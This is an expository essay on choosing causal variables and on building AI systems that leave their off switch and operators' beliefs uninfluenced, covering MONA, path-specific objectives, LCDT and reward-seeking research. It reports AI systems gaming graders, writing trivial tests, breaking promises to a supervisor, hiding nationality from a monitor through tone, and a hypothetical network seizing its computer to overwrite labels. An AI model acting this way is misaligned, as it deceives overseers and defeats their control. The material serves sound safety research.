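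We can repair the model by leaving out one activity. If we leave out sleep and hold work and the other activities fixed, an extra hour of exercise means an hour less sleep, and the index falls by 1. If we leave out work instead, the extra hour replaces an hour of work, and the index rises by 3. A designer who wants a system to hold "the rest of the person's day" fixed therefore has to choose which activity the exercise replaces.

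One name can also refer to two variables that usually agree. Janzing and Garrido Mejia give the example of outdoor temperature, which might mean the air temperature right around a sensor or the average over the whole region. The two mostly match when people only observe them, but someone who warms the sensor with their hand changes only one. No one could tell from past records which one a designer meant by "the temperature".

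### Woodward's list

James Woodward has proposed criteria for choosing variables, assuming that some choices serve causal analysis better than others. The criteria depend on the researcher's goal, so someone who only wants to predict may choose different variables. But he argues that once the goal is causal explanation, the system under study determines which variables serve it, regardless of the researcher's preferences.

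Some of his criteria concern whether causal questions have answers. Each variable should be a well-defined target for intervention, meaning there is a fact about what changing it would involve. Changing it should also have an unambiguous effect on the variables of interest. Changing total cholesterol, for example, has no unambiguous effect on heart disease. The variables should also be independently fixable, so that each can take any of its values whatever values the others take. The four activities fail this last test, as does a set that contains LDL, HDL and their total.

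Woodward would also leave out possibilities that are not serious. McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* gives the example of a person who throws a lever that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left-hand one. Both tracks lead to the station, so the train arrives either way. Suppose the model has a separate variable for each track, representing whether there is a train on it. If we hold the left-hand track empty, as it actually is, the arrival depends on whether there is a train on the right-hand track, so throwing the lever counts as a cause of the arrival. If the model instead has one variable for which track the train takes, the train arrives whichever value that variable has, so the lever is not a cause. Most people would agree with the second model. The first gives the odd result because it includes a situation in which both tracks are empty, which can't happen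 if there is exactly one train and it has to take one of them.

Woodward's other criteria compare variables that may all be usable. He prefers variables that people can manipulate and measure. He denies that this makes the choice depend only on facts about people, because physics often explains why people can control some quantities and not others. The pressure of a gas, for example, stays steady long enough for people to work with it, but most quantities one could define from the motions of its molecules do not. He also prefers variables whose correlations have causal explanations, variables that need few causal arrows between them, and relationships that remain stable when circumstances change. He counts it against a set of variables if it can't express a dependence that people want to know about. A model that contains only total cholesterol, for instance, can't represent the protection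 that HDL gives.

Woodward recommends causes that are proportional, or just specific enough for their effects. Suppose a pigeon pecks only at red objects. "The object was scarlet" is too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one, and "the object was coloured" is too broad. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, objects that such requirements don't single out the variables that seem natural. A variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan also matches the pecking perfectly, since the pigeon pecks at scarlet objects and ignores cyan ones. We could exclude this variable by requiring its values to cover every colour the object might have had, but somebody would then have to decide which colours those are.

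### When an intervention is well defined

Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, proposes two conditions for a well-defined intervention on X in a study of its effect on Y:

- The effect of X on Y is sufficiently determinate under ideal interventions, which free X from its usual causes, affect Y only through X, and are independent of Y's other causes.
- Researchers can work out that effect from the intervention they actually have, either directly or by some indirect method.

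The ideal interventions only have to be conceivable. Nobody can double the distance to the moon, but Newton's theory determines what would happen to the tides if someone did.

Separating these conditions helps explain why researchers disagree about what can be a cause. The statistician Paul Holland allowed only things that could be treatments in an experiment, such as drugs and diets. Dong finds this too strict because it excludes attributes such as mass, whose effects scientists can identify well. Others require that every way of setting X to a given value lead to the same results for Y. Dong replies that results can be inconsistent for two reasons. If the variable combines things with different effects, as total cholesterol does, researchers should consider replacing it. If the interventions had side effects on Y, the variable may still be good, and researchers may be able to correct for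 those side effects.

Judea Pearl defines the effect of X by an ideal intervention on X alone and treats the flaws of real interventions as a separate matter. Dong largely agrees but thinks Pearl underestimates how much trouble some variables cause. Dong gives the example of race, where people who disagree about whether it is biological, social or partly both would disagree about what an ideal intervention on it would change. More data would not necessarily resolve this, because the disagreement is mainly about what race is. Designers who want a system to hold its operators' "autonomy" fixed may have a similar problem. One designer might count an operator who follows the system's good advice as autonomous and another might not, even if they agree on everything the operator did.

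When a variable combines two things with different effects, Dong recommends replacing it with its parts if the ambiguity is too great. Changing total cholesterol while holding LDL fixed amounts to intervening on HDL, so it is not a more careful way to intervene on the total. But splitting variables has drawbacks, because coarse variables are easier to measure and cover more cases. The effects of nearly all coarse variables also depend to some degree on context. For example, ecologists have found that more diverse ecosystems tend to be more stable, but two equally diverse habitats can differ in stability because their species interact differently. Diversity may still be a usable cause of stability if the comparison covers only habitats with similar interactions. Researchers therefore have to decide how much ambiguity they can accept.

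Holding a variable fixed can also fail. Dong supposes that a student's sex has a well-defined overall effect on their choice of college major. But Dong doubts that existing data could show the direct effect of sex with social bias held fixed, because all of the data come from a society in which that bias is always present.

### Whether causation is relative to a variable set

Adding a variable can change which causal relations a model contains. Woodward's *Making Things Happen* defines a direct cause relative to a set of variables. X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while further interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed. In a model of the gas grill that contains only the knob and the flame, the knob is a direct cause of the flame. If we add the gas level, the knob is no longer a direct cause, because turning it does not change the flame while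 the gas level is held fixed.

The philosopher Michael Strevens objected that causation would then depend on a subjective choice of variables. In reply, Woodward kept direct causation relative to the variable set but made the broader notion of a contributing cause independent of it. Under his revised definition, X is a contributing cause of Y if there is some variable set, known or unknown, in which a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y and changing X changes Y while the variables off that chain stay fixed. The knob is therefore a contributing cause of the flame whether or not anyone's model includes gas.

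The contraceptive pill illustrates the drawback of this revision. When the pill's two effects on thrombosis cancel exactly, no intervention on the pill changes the rate of thrombosis in a model that contains only the pill and thrombosis, so the pill is not a direct cause in that model. But it is a contributing cause, because it changes the rate in a larger model when pregnancy is held fixed. Someone who knows only that the pill is a contributing cause knows that holding some other variable fixed would reveal its effect, but not which variable. This fits badly with Woodward's aim of connecting causal knowledge to knowledge of how to change things.

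Defenders of relativity would therefore make contributing causes relative to a variable set as well. They argue that a causal question always concerns a limited system, with parts we might change, an outside from which we would change them, and a background we take for granted. Choosing variables is a way of drawing these divisions. This need not make causation subjective in the way Strevens feared. Both sides agree on what would happen to thrombosis if women took the pill and nothing else changed their chance of pregnancy. They disagree only about whether to call the pill a cause in a model that leaves pregnancy out.

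For a designer, it is more important that direct causation is relative to the choice of variables, because neither side disputes this. Suppose a designer instructs a system not to count its direct influence on the off switch. If the model contains only the system's action and the switch, the instruction covers all of the system's influence on the switch. If someone adds a variable for the current in the wire between them, the same influence becomes indirect, and the instruction no longer covers it. The designer has to either name the causal routes to cut or cut every route from the system's choice to the switch.

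### Apt for a purpose

A causal model is only mathematics until someone states what its variables stand for. McDonald therefore treats aptness as a relation between a model, an interpretation of its variables and the situation it represents, and adds that it also depends on a purpose. An apt model must at least be accurate. Philosophers also agree on three requirements for its variables:

- Exclusivity: two values of one variable can't both occur.
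- Exhaustivity: the values of a variable cover all the possibilities.
- Distinctness: values of different variables can occur together.

Each requirement depends on what counts as possible. A variable for the colour of a bell pepper might need to cover only the colours that peppers can have, or the whole visible spectrum. The variables for the two railway tracks are distinct if there could have been a second train, but not if the number of trains is fixed at one. McDonald calls the ways a situation could have gone its modal profile, and proposes judging a model's accuracy relative to such a profile.

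The choice of variables also limits which possibilities a model can represent. In McDonald's example, a variable records whether a child is taller than 36 inches. Both of its values presuppose that the child exists, so the model can't represent the possibility that there is no child. Similarly, a variable with the values "pressed" and "not pressed" presupposes that there is an off switch. If a system can remove the switch, a boundary defined only by these two values doesn't determine how the system should evaluate removing it. The values are then no longer exhaustive, even if the variable worked well for every plan the designers had considered.

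Some philosophers, like Woodward, also require a model to leave out possibilities that are not serious, such as a visit from the stranger with the antibiotics. If people's interests determine which possibilities are serious, then whether one particular event caused another depends partly on people. McDonald points out that a philosopher could accept this and still be a realist about the underlying causal structure. The requirement is risky for designers, because a capable system may take an option that they dismissed as far-fetched.

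### Rival sets for one system

Even variables that are independently fixable and have unambiguous effects can have rivals, as weight and anxiety did in their sum and difference. Spirtes considers two particles on a line, neither of which affects the other. Let P₁ and P₂ be their positions, and define

C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂.

C and D determine both positions, so neither description is missing information. Suppose the particles start at 2 and 3.

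| Action | P₁ | P₂ | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Set P₁ to 0 with P₂ unchanged | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Set C to 4 with D unchanged | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Setting P₁ alone changes both C and D, and setting C alone moves both particles. An agent that holds P₂ fixed therefore has a different boundary from one that holds D fixed, although both can describe the particles completely.

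The positions seem to be the right variables because each belongs to one place. Changing C at an instant without changing D would require moving both particles in a coordinated way, and if the particles are far apart, no signal could travel fast enough to coordinate them. Spirtes grants that this might settle the matter for the particles but doubts that it helps in most other cases. Predictions about an intervention apply even if it happens by accident, so it does not matter whether anyone could bring it about reliably. Many variables that interest scientists also have no separate locations. Inflation and gross domestic product belong to the same economy, and a drug could naturally change total cholesterol without changing the difference between LDL and HDL.

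Using C and D makes causal inference harder. If the positions are independent and vary equally, C and D have a correlation of 0.8, although neither affects the other and they have no common cause. The positions are not causes of C and D, because C and D are only another way of describing them. If one position affects the other, the translated model can contain a causal loop, which is harder to infer from data. These are good reasons to prefer the positions, but they do not make any statement about C and D false.

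*Green and grue causal variables* extends this result to linear causal models and explores how far interventions, or a preference for simpler systems, can help to choose between rival sets. The title refers to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. "Grue" sounds artificial to us, but someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart, "bleen", would need to mention a date to define "green". Interventions can break this symmetry only if someone has already settled which actions change P₁ alone and which change C alone, for instance by choosing a set of elementary actions. Omar and Sofia's difficulty therefore arises here too.

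### Factored spaces

In another of Spirtes's examples, A and B are unconnected variables, each of which is 0 or 1, and C is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If a model contains only C, we can change C by changing either A or B, and we have no reason to prefer either. If we add A to the model, changing C while holding A fixed means changing B, whereas if we add B instead, changing C while holding B fixed means changing A.

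*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework in which all three variables can appear together. The possible states of a system form a grid whose axes, called factors, vary independently. Every variable is a function of position in the grid, and its history is the set of factors it depends on. (The full definition also covers cases where we already know that some event has happened.) A and B have four joint states, which we can arrange in a two-by-two grid in three ways.

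| Factors | History of A | History of B | History of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A and B |
| A and C | A | A and C | C |
| B and C | B and C | B | C |

So whether C is a basic variable or derived from others depends on which factors are chosen. If A and B are fair coin tosses, all three grids fit the probabilities. If each toss instead gives 1 with probability 0.8, the two grids that use C as a factor no longer fit, because C is not independent of A or of B. For example, C is 1 with probability 0.2 when A is 1 and 0.8 when A is 0. Data can exclude some factorisations in this way, just as Papineau used independence to exclude some causal models. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that every distribution also has a trivial model with a single factor, and may have many others.

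The framework is useful for variables such as total cholesterol, which ordinary causal diagrams handle badly. Suppose the average of a set of measurements affects an outcome. Once someone knows either the average or the separate measurements, learning the other adds no information about the outcome. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no ordinary causal diagram matches this pattern exactly. In a factored space, the measurements and their average are different functions of the same factors. Two variables are independent for all probabilities of the factors if and only if they have no factor in common.

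A designer could use a factorisation to check whether a variable can stay the same while others change. If the system's action and the variable share no factor, the variable doesn't depend on the action. But the reliability of this check depends on the choice of factors, so a privileged set of variables would require a privileged factorisation.

### Ruling choices out and ranking them

A variable set is unusable for a given purpose if the questions that matter for that purpose have no definite answers in it. A set can be unusable for this reason if it lacks independent fixability, exclusivity, exhaustivity, distinctness or unambiguous effects. Whether it meets these criteria depends on the effect of interest, which determines how much ambiguity is harmful, and on the range of possibilities, which determines whether the values are exhaustive. Once someone has specified both, whether the set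 passes is a matter of fact. The designers of the diet program, for example, cannot make total cholesterol a good variable for heart disease by deciding to treat it as one.

Stability, ease of measurement, proportionality and a small number of arrows only rank the variable sets that remain, and these criteria can conflict. For example, total cholesterol is easier to measure than its parts, but its relation to heart disease is less stable. Independence can both exclude sets and rank them. It can exclude a factorisation that does not fit the data, but when C and D are correlated for no causal reason, the correlation only makes them a less convenient description.

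Suppose designers want a system to hold "human control" fixed, and they measure it as the sum of two scores out of 10, one for how reliably the off switch works and one for how well informed the operators are. If both scores start at 5, a plan that disables the switch (0) and sends the operators complete reports (10) leaves the sum at 10. If the designers want to be able to stop the system in an emergency, the sum is as unsuitable as total cholesterol, and they should use the two scores separately. But the criteria do not tell them whether to hold both scores fixed. They may want to fix only the switch's reliability and have the system count improvements in how well informed the operators are.

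## Specifying held-fixed variables in a learned model

Designers may decide that a system should hold the reliability of its off switch fixed, but not how well informed its operators are. They still have to build that decision into the system. If they wrote the system's causal model themselves, they could delete an arrow from it. But a neural network learns its model from data and stores it as many numbers, none of which is labeled "off switch".

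The designers can put the boundary in three places. They can arrange the training so that influence on the switch never earns a reward. They can use variables that their code defines, such as the system's inputs, outputs and time steps. Or they can look for the network's representation of the switch and cut the arrows there. That representation is closest to what the designers care about, but hardest to find.

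### Training that does not reward influence

In *Partial Agency*, Demski argues that ordinary supervised learning, where a program trains on questions with stored correct answers, already leaves some influence unrewarded. Suppose a network could answer one question in a way that slightly lowers its score on that question but makes a later one easier. Each score adjusts the parts of the network that produced that answer, so the first score weakens the parts that manipulate. The later score strengthens the parts that answer the easier question, but these may have done nothing to make it easier, and Demski compares them to parasites. Unless the same parts do both, the manipulation tends to die out, even though the network would score better overall with it.

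To put a boundary here, designers have to specify how the feedback divides into trials and what each score can adjust, but they don't have to define the switch for the network. They can check the boundary by reading the training code to see whether influencing the switch could raise any score.

This check covers the training but not the network it produces. Demski warns that a selection process can be indifferent to something without producing agents that are indifferent to it. Suppose no score in training depends on the switch and no network gets a chance to touch it. A network that ignores the switch then scores the same as one that would disable it at the first opportunity, so training favours neither.

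The argument about parasites also weakens if the network develops an inner optimiser, a part that searches for ways to reach some goal. Other parts lack the information needed to exploit its plans, so all the feedback strengthens the same structure. An inner optimiser could also give short-sighted answers throughout training while having goals that extend beyond training.

Wei Dai, in the discussion below the essay, objected that the boundary could fail even within a single question. Supervised learning is supposed to make a network change its output to match the stored label, without changing the label. But training might produce a network whose goal is for its output to equal whatever the computer's memory holds at the label's address. This network would answer a very wide range of questions well, because changing its output is the easiest way to get a match. If it later learned enough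 about the computer, it could take over the machine by outputting a string that exploits a software flaw, and then overwrite the label.

Another participant thought this very unlikely. He expected training to produce goals that are simple to state in terms of the network's inputs, much as evolution gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a wish to spread their DNA. The reply was that with varied enough data and long enough training, a network with a simpler goal would score worse than one whose goal concerns the label. Labelling errors make the problem more pressing, because if 2 per cent of the labels are wrong, a network that always gives the true answer scores 98 per cent, and one that also predicts the errors can score higher.

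### An outer loop that restores the incentive

In early experiments, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*) showed that a change elsewhere in the training can undo this kind of boundary. Their learners could improve their scores by changing the data they would meet later. They call an incentive hidden if no amount of training would lead the learner to act on it more often than chance.

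In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each have mean 0, so its best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number but, if the first number normally has a variance of 1, removes an expected squared error of 1 from the next round. The designers want the learner to forgo this gain.

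In another test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's reward by 0.5 in the present round and lowers it by 1 in the next. An agent that counts only the present round should therefore defect, and Krueger and colleagues treat defection as a pass.

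Learners with ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly alters the settings that control how they learn. With large populations, the learners often failed. A learner that happens to cooperate meets better rounds later, so it scores well and gets copied. Each learner's own update rule still counts only the present round, so inspecting that rule alone would not reveal the influence of later rounds.

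The outer loop had this effect even when it acted after every round, which a longer time horizon cannot explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it also picked up a correlation between cooperating and higher reward, since an agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a round ago, and so its reward tends to be higher. To test this, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each action from experience. The learner was trained only on immediate rewards and acted at random 10 per cent of the time. In three runs out of five, it kept cooperating in about 80 to 90 per cent of rounds.

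If an agent's move matches its previous one nine times in ten, whichever move it makes, its average reward in the rounds where it cooperates is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1. In the rounds where it defects, the average is 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.4. Cooperating looks better, although the agent can no longer influence its previous move. The learner is treating its action as evidence about something it should hold fixed, as evidential decision theorists do in Newcomb's problem. A learner that only averages past rewards can therefore fail to hold a variable fixed, even though nobody removed that restriction from its objective.

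Krueger and colleagues tried to restore the boundary by rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited whichever learner came next. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time with ten learners and the shortest interval.

The remedy did not work in a simulated news service, where showing people an article increases their interest in its topic and drives some users away. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but also made users' interests drift faster and further. At equal accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused more drift only above 60 per cent accuracy, so a weak learner may pass a test that a stronger one would fail. Even perfectly hiding the incentive leaves some drift, because a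 recommender can still change its users by accident.

### Training that favours reward-seeking

Wei Dai's network targeted the label instead of the question. Researchers have since looked for something similar in language models trained by reinforcement learning, where an automated grader scores each attempt at a task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

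Ordinary tests can't detect this when the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, because a reward-seeker and a model that follows the developers' intentions then behave alike. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and the users or developers prefer another, while in the other copy's documents the preferences are the other way round. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as

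rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when the grader opposes it.

Teaching one copy of the model that the grader likes a style would not be enough, since the model might infer that users like it too, or use the style just because training mentioned it. If the model is taught that the grader and another authority prefer conflicting styles, it has to choose between them.

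The method was applied to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the task without that tool.

| | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
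| Later version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap between the grader and other authorities also tended to grow during the run, while gaps among the other authorities changed comparatively little. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its mean gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

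The trend may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji did not replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The o3 results also concern what a model does to satisfy its grader, and none shows a model tampering with the grader or a stored label. But they show that a network can learn to track the process that scores it, which the sceptic who replied to Wei Dai considered too complicated to expect.

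Training can make such a tendency more common even if the reward function never mentions it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy learner whose reward depends only on the quality of its actions. Actions also differ in some other trait, which the reward function leaves out. The trait became more common when it went together with quality and less common when it went with poor quality. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, tracked these changes closely. In its simplest form,

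change in the trait's share = covariance of reward and trait ÷ average reward.

Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10 per cent of its attempts. Those attempts earn 0.8 on average and the rest earn 0.6, so the overall average is 0.62. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018. Dividing it by 0.62 gives 0.029, so the share of attempts with such reasoning rises by 2.9 points to 12.9 per cent. If the model never reasons about its grader, the covariance is zero and the share stays at zero.

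*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring such pressures, so that researchers can test competing arguments about why a trait spreads during training. One such argument is the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A trick that suits only 1 per cent of tasks earns reward only on those tasks, while working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them. The evidence for the hypothesis is a toy model in which reward-seeking could start out rarer and still dominate by the end if the training was varied enough.

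Reward-seeking is a problem for designers who rely on training to teach a network which variables to hold fixed. When a network learns the wrong goal, designers usually add training examples on which pursuing that goal scores badly. But a reward-seeking network that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores well on those examples too.

### Boundaries in time steps, inputs and outputs

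A variable that the designers' code defines does not depend on what the network has learned. The program tracks the current time step and the numbers it is adding up, so a designer can use these to specify a boundary exactly. A stop-gradient is one such boundary.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, put the boundary between one time step and the next. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training favours actions that maximise the reward for the current step plus the expected rewards for all later steps. MONA replaces the later rewards with approval, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be:

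ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards
MONA: reward now + overseer's approval.

The overseer can consider an action's predicted long-term effects, but must judge the action without seeing its actual results. The system can therefore learn long plans if each step looks good to the overseer at the time.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, each of which allows cheating that takes at least two steps. The simplest is a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The system earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode is supposed to end when the camera detects the first box falling in, but a system that first pushes a box in front of the camera can get both into the hole. If the honest route takes 10 steps and the cheating route takes 25, they earn 0.90 and 1.75, so ordinary training favours cheating. Under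 MONA, the system did not learn to block the camera. The blocking move loses 0.01 and brings no reward in that step, and an overseer who wants one box in the hole has no reason to approve of it.

The other environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In one, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code that must pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the model received less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

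In the remaining environment, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accepts or rejects it from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, the right decision agrees with the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time and with nationality 100 per cent of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, which avoided the penalty and let it make better decisions than the permitted information allows. For a Welsh applicant, a summary described expenses just below income as a very low debt ratio, and for an otherwise identical English applicant it warned of very little disposable income. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, performance fell sharply for the model with ordinary training but hardly changed for the MONA model.

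An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could do better by controlling that variable directly. Under ordinary training, the agent provably has such an incentive for every current and later state and reward, whereas under MONA it has one only for the current state, reward and approval. Designers can check this from a diagram of the training setup, without looking inside the network.

The boundary does not prevent unwanted behaviour within a single step. The programming model could, without planning ahead, write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than what the overseer can judge accurately. If the program scores each announcement separately, the forecaster that makes an event rarer to predict it better also gains within one step. A short horizon alone would not remove this incentive, so the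 forecaster needs a stop-gradient around the event's probability.

The system can also influence approval. It has an incentive to make an action look useful to whoever approves it, so a message that persuades the operators could earn approval immediately. The boundary also fails if approval depends on results. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues tried calculating approval from how well a frozen copy of the model made the decision. The model writing the summaries soon learned to convey nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries.

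MONA removes an incentive from training, but the trained system may still carry out plans over several steps. It might have picked up the habit elsewhere, as Demski's distinction between the selection process and the agent suggests. MONA also rules out good plans that no overseer understands. An early move by AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, looked like a blunder to experts, and a system trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. Partly for this reason, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for the systems of their time. They propose it for future systems whose strategies people may be unable to evaluate.

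Giving the system a goal that concerns only its output, such as producing a certain kind of text, isn't enough to avoid influence. Any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs by giving each output a score equal to its expected effect on the world, and the two goals then recommend the same outputs. A definition of output-only goals therefore has to exclude scores calculated from consequences, but the form of a score doesn't show whether it was calculated that way.

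### Path-specific objectives

None of these boundaries is defined in terms of the switch. A system can hold fixed what its designers care about only if its objective refers to the relevant part of its model.

Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed objectives of this kind in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call a part of the world delicate if the agent should not use it as a means to its ends. The agent then maximises only the effect of its actions that does not pass through the delicate part. If a is an action, M(a) is the delicate variable's response to it and J is the agent's objective, an ordinary agent maximises the expected value of J(a, M(a)). The path-specific agent maximises

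the expected value of J(a, M(a₀)),

where a₀ is a baseline action that stays the same while the agent compares its options.

This calculation separated persuasion from mistakes in the example of three plans. It ranked the persuasive plan by the 15 per cent chance that it would be stopped without the persuasion, which left the careful plan ahead.

The designers have to specify a causal model, a delicate variable and a baseline, which is more than they would have to specify for a boundary in the training. Making the operators' beliefs the delicate variable, for example, would be an error. Operators stop the system less often when they notice it making fewer mistakes, so that effect also passes through their beliefs, and the system would ignore it. The designers have to cut the arrow from the system's messages to the operators' beliefs and keep the arrow from its mistakes to those beliefs.

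The baseline matters because the system may already send the operators a weekly report. If the baseline includes the report, the system evaluates every plan as if the operators had read it. If the baseline is sending nothing, it assumes they haven't, and may choose a plan that makes sense only for uninformed operators.

If the designers wrote the causal model, they can check whether the system has any incentive to control the delicate variable. They can also test figures such as the 15 per cent by running the persuasive plan with neutral messages, if they can agree on which messages are neutral. Even then, the system can still affect the delicate variable by accident, and it can influence the operators through any route the model leaves out.

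### LCDT and the problem of saying what an agent is

LCDT, a version of causal decision theory that Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed in 2021, would spare designers from listing delicate variables one by one. An LCDT agent cuts every arrow from its decision to the decisions of other agents. When comparing options, it assumes other agents will behave as it expected before it considered any particular option. It has no reason to persuade or deceive other agents, because it calculates as though it can't influence what they do.

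In the example of three plans, the operators stop the system 30, 12 or 10 per cent of the time. Suppose the system initially thinks it is equally likely to choose each plan. It then expects to be stopped about 17 per cent of the time, the average of the three figures, and uses this number for every plan, so each is worth about 8.3. The system no longer has an incentive to persuade the operators, or to avoid being stopped by making fewer mistakes. If the careful plan takes even slightly more effort than the old one, the system keeps the old plan. A path-specific objective can distinguish persuasion from making fewer mistakes, whereas LCDT cuts both causal paths because both lead to a person's decision.

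Researchers who want a myopic agent, one that disregards certain consequences of its actions, have had trouble specifying what it should disregard. Hubinger defends LCDT as a demonstration that this is at most as hard as specifying what counts as an agent, and he suspects that easier ways exist. He adds that people already know how to build myopic optimisers if performance doesn't matter, but they don't know how to build one that obeys humans at any level of ability.

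One critic agreed that LCDT removes the incentives it targets but expected the resulting system to be useless. Suppose the system's task is to simulate a group of people working through a question. The simulated people are agents, so the system would reason as if no change it made to the simulation could affect what they do, or even whether they exist.

Hubinger's reduction helps only if designers can specify agency. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), by David Abel and colleagues, argues that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference. They consider four properties that philosophers and biologists have proposed as essential to agency: having a boundary with the surroundings, being the source of one's own actions, having goals, and adapting to circumstances. Each depends on prior choices. For example, almost anything has a goal if we can call whatever it does its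 goal, so we need a rule for which goals count, and the frame supplies that rule.

An LCDT system would therefore need a frame as well. Suppose the operators hand their job over to a program that stops the system after three errors. Under a frame that treats any goal-directed controller as an agent, the system holds the program's behaviour fixed. Under a frame that requires agents to learn, the program isn't an agent, so the system counts the benefit of hiding errors from it.

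This does not refute Hubinger, since his claim was only about relative difficulty. Designers could also stipulate a frame, for instance by telling the system to cut its influence on human decisions rather than on agents in general. But LCDT was attractive because "agent" seemed to name a natural kind that a system could recognise for itself. If designers have to supply the frame, they are again choosing which arrows to cut, and the system must apply their frame instead of one it has learned.

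### Whether a network contains the variable

A path-specific objective or LCDT works as intended only if the designers can find, within the learned model, the variable they want to hold fixed. A programmer can overwrite a specific number in a network without knowing which numbers, if any, represent the switch.

Researchers often use causal abstraction to specify these variables. They propose a small causal model with named variables and look for an abstraction map, a function that takes each internal state of the network to a state of the small model. To test the map, they run the network on two inputs, take the part of the internal state that supposedly encodes one variable in the first run, and copy it into the second. If the map is right, the network's output should change as the small model predicts.

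To see why this test may not be enough, suppose a network predicts whether a stairway light is on. The light has one switch upstairs and one downstairs, and is on when exactly one of them is up. Suppose also that one layer of the network has a different state for each combination of switch positions.

| State | Upstairs | Downstairs | Do they differ? | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | down | down | no | off |
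| 2 | down | up | yes | on |
| 3 | up | down | yes | on |
| 4 | up | up | no | off |

One map reads off the positions of the two switches, and another reads off the upstairs position and whether the switches differ. If we start in state 1 and change "upstairs" from down to up, the result depends on the map. Under the first, we hold the downstairs position fixed, so the network moves to state 3 and its output changes to "on". Under the second, we hold "differ" fixed, so the network moves to state 4 and its output stays "off". Both maps predict every output correctly, so the test does not favour either. Garrabrant and colleagues' factored spaces had the same ambiguity, because any two of these three variables can serve as the basic ones.

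Denis Sutter and colleagues generalised the difficulty in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). They prove that if the maps can be arbitrarily complicated, then for any network and any algorithm, some map will match the two. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and that every possible output can be reached from each layer's states. They also ran an experiment on language models with random rather than learned weights, where the task was to work out who receives an object in a sentence that mentions two people. The models could not do the task, but the maps still passed the test with 100 per cent accuracy, so a sufficiently flexible map can evidently supply structure that the network lacks.

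Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps. Suppose the stairway network places its four states at the corners of a square, with the upstairs position running from left to right and the downstairs position from bottom to top. A straight line can separate "up" from "down" for either switch, but it can't separate states 2 and 3 from states 1 and 4, because each pair lies at opposite corners. The linear restriction selects the positions over "differ". If the network had placed its states differently, the restriction could have selected "differ" instead, so the answer depends on the network and not only on the researcher. But this assumes that networks encode their concepts linearly, and Sutter and colleagues conclude that we learn little from causal abstraction without some assumption of this kind.

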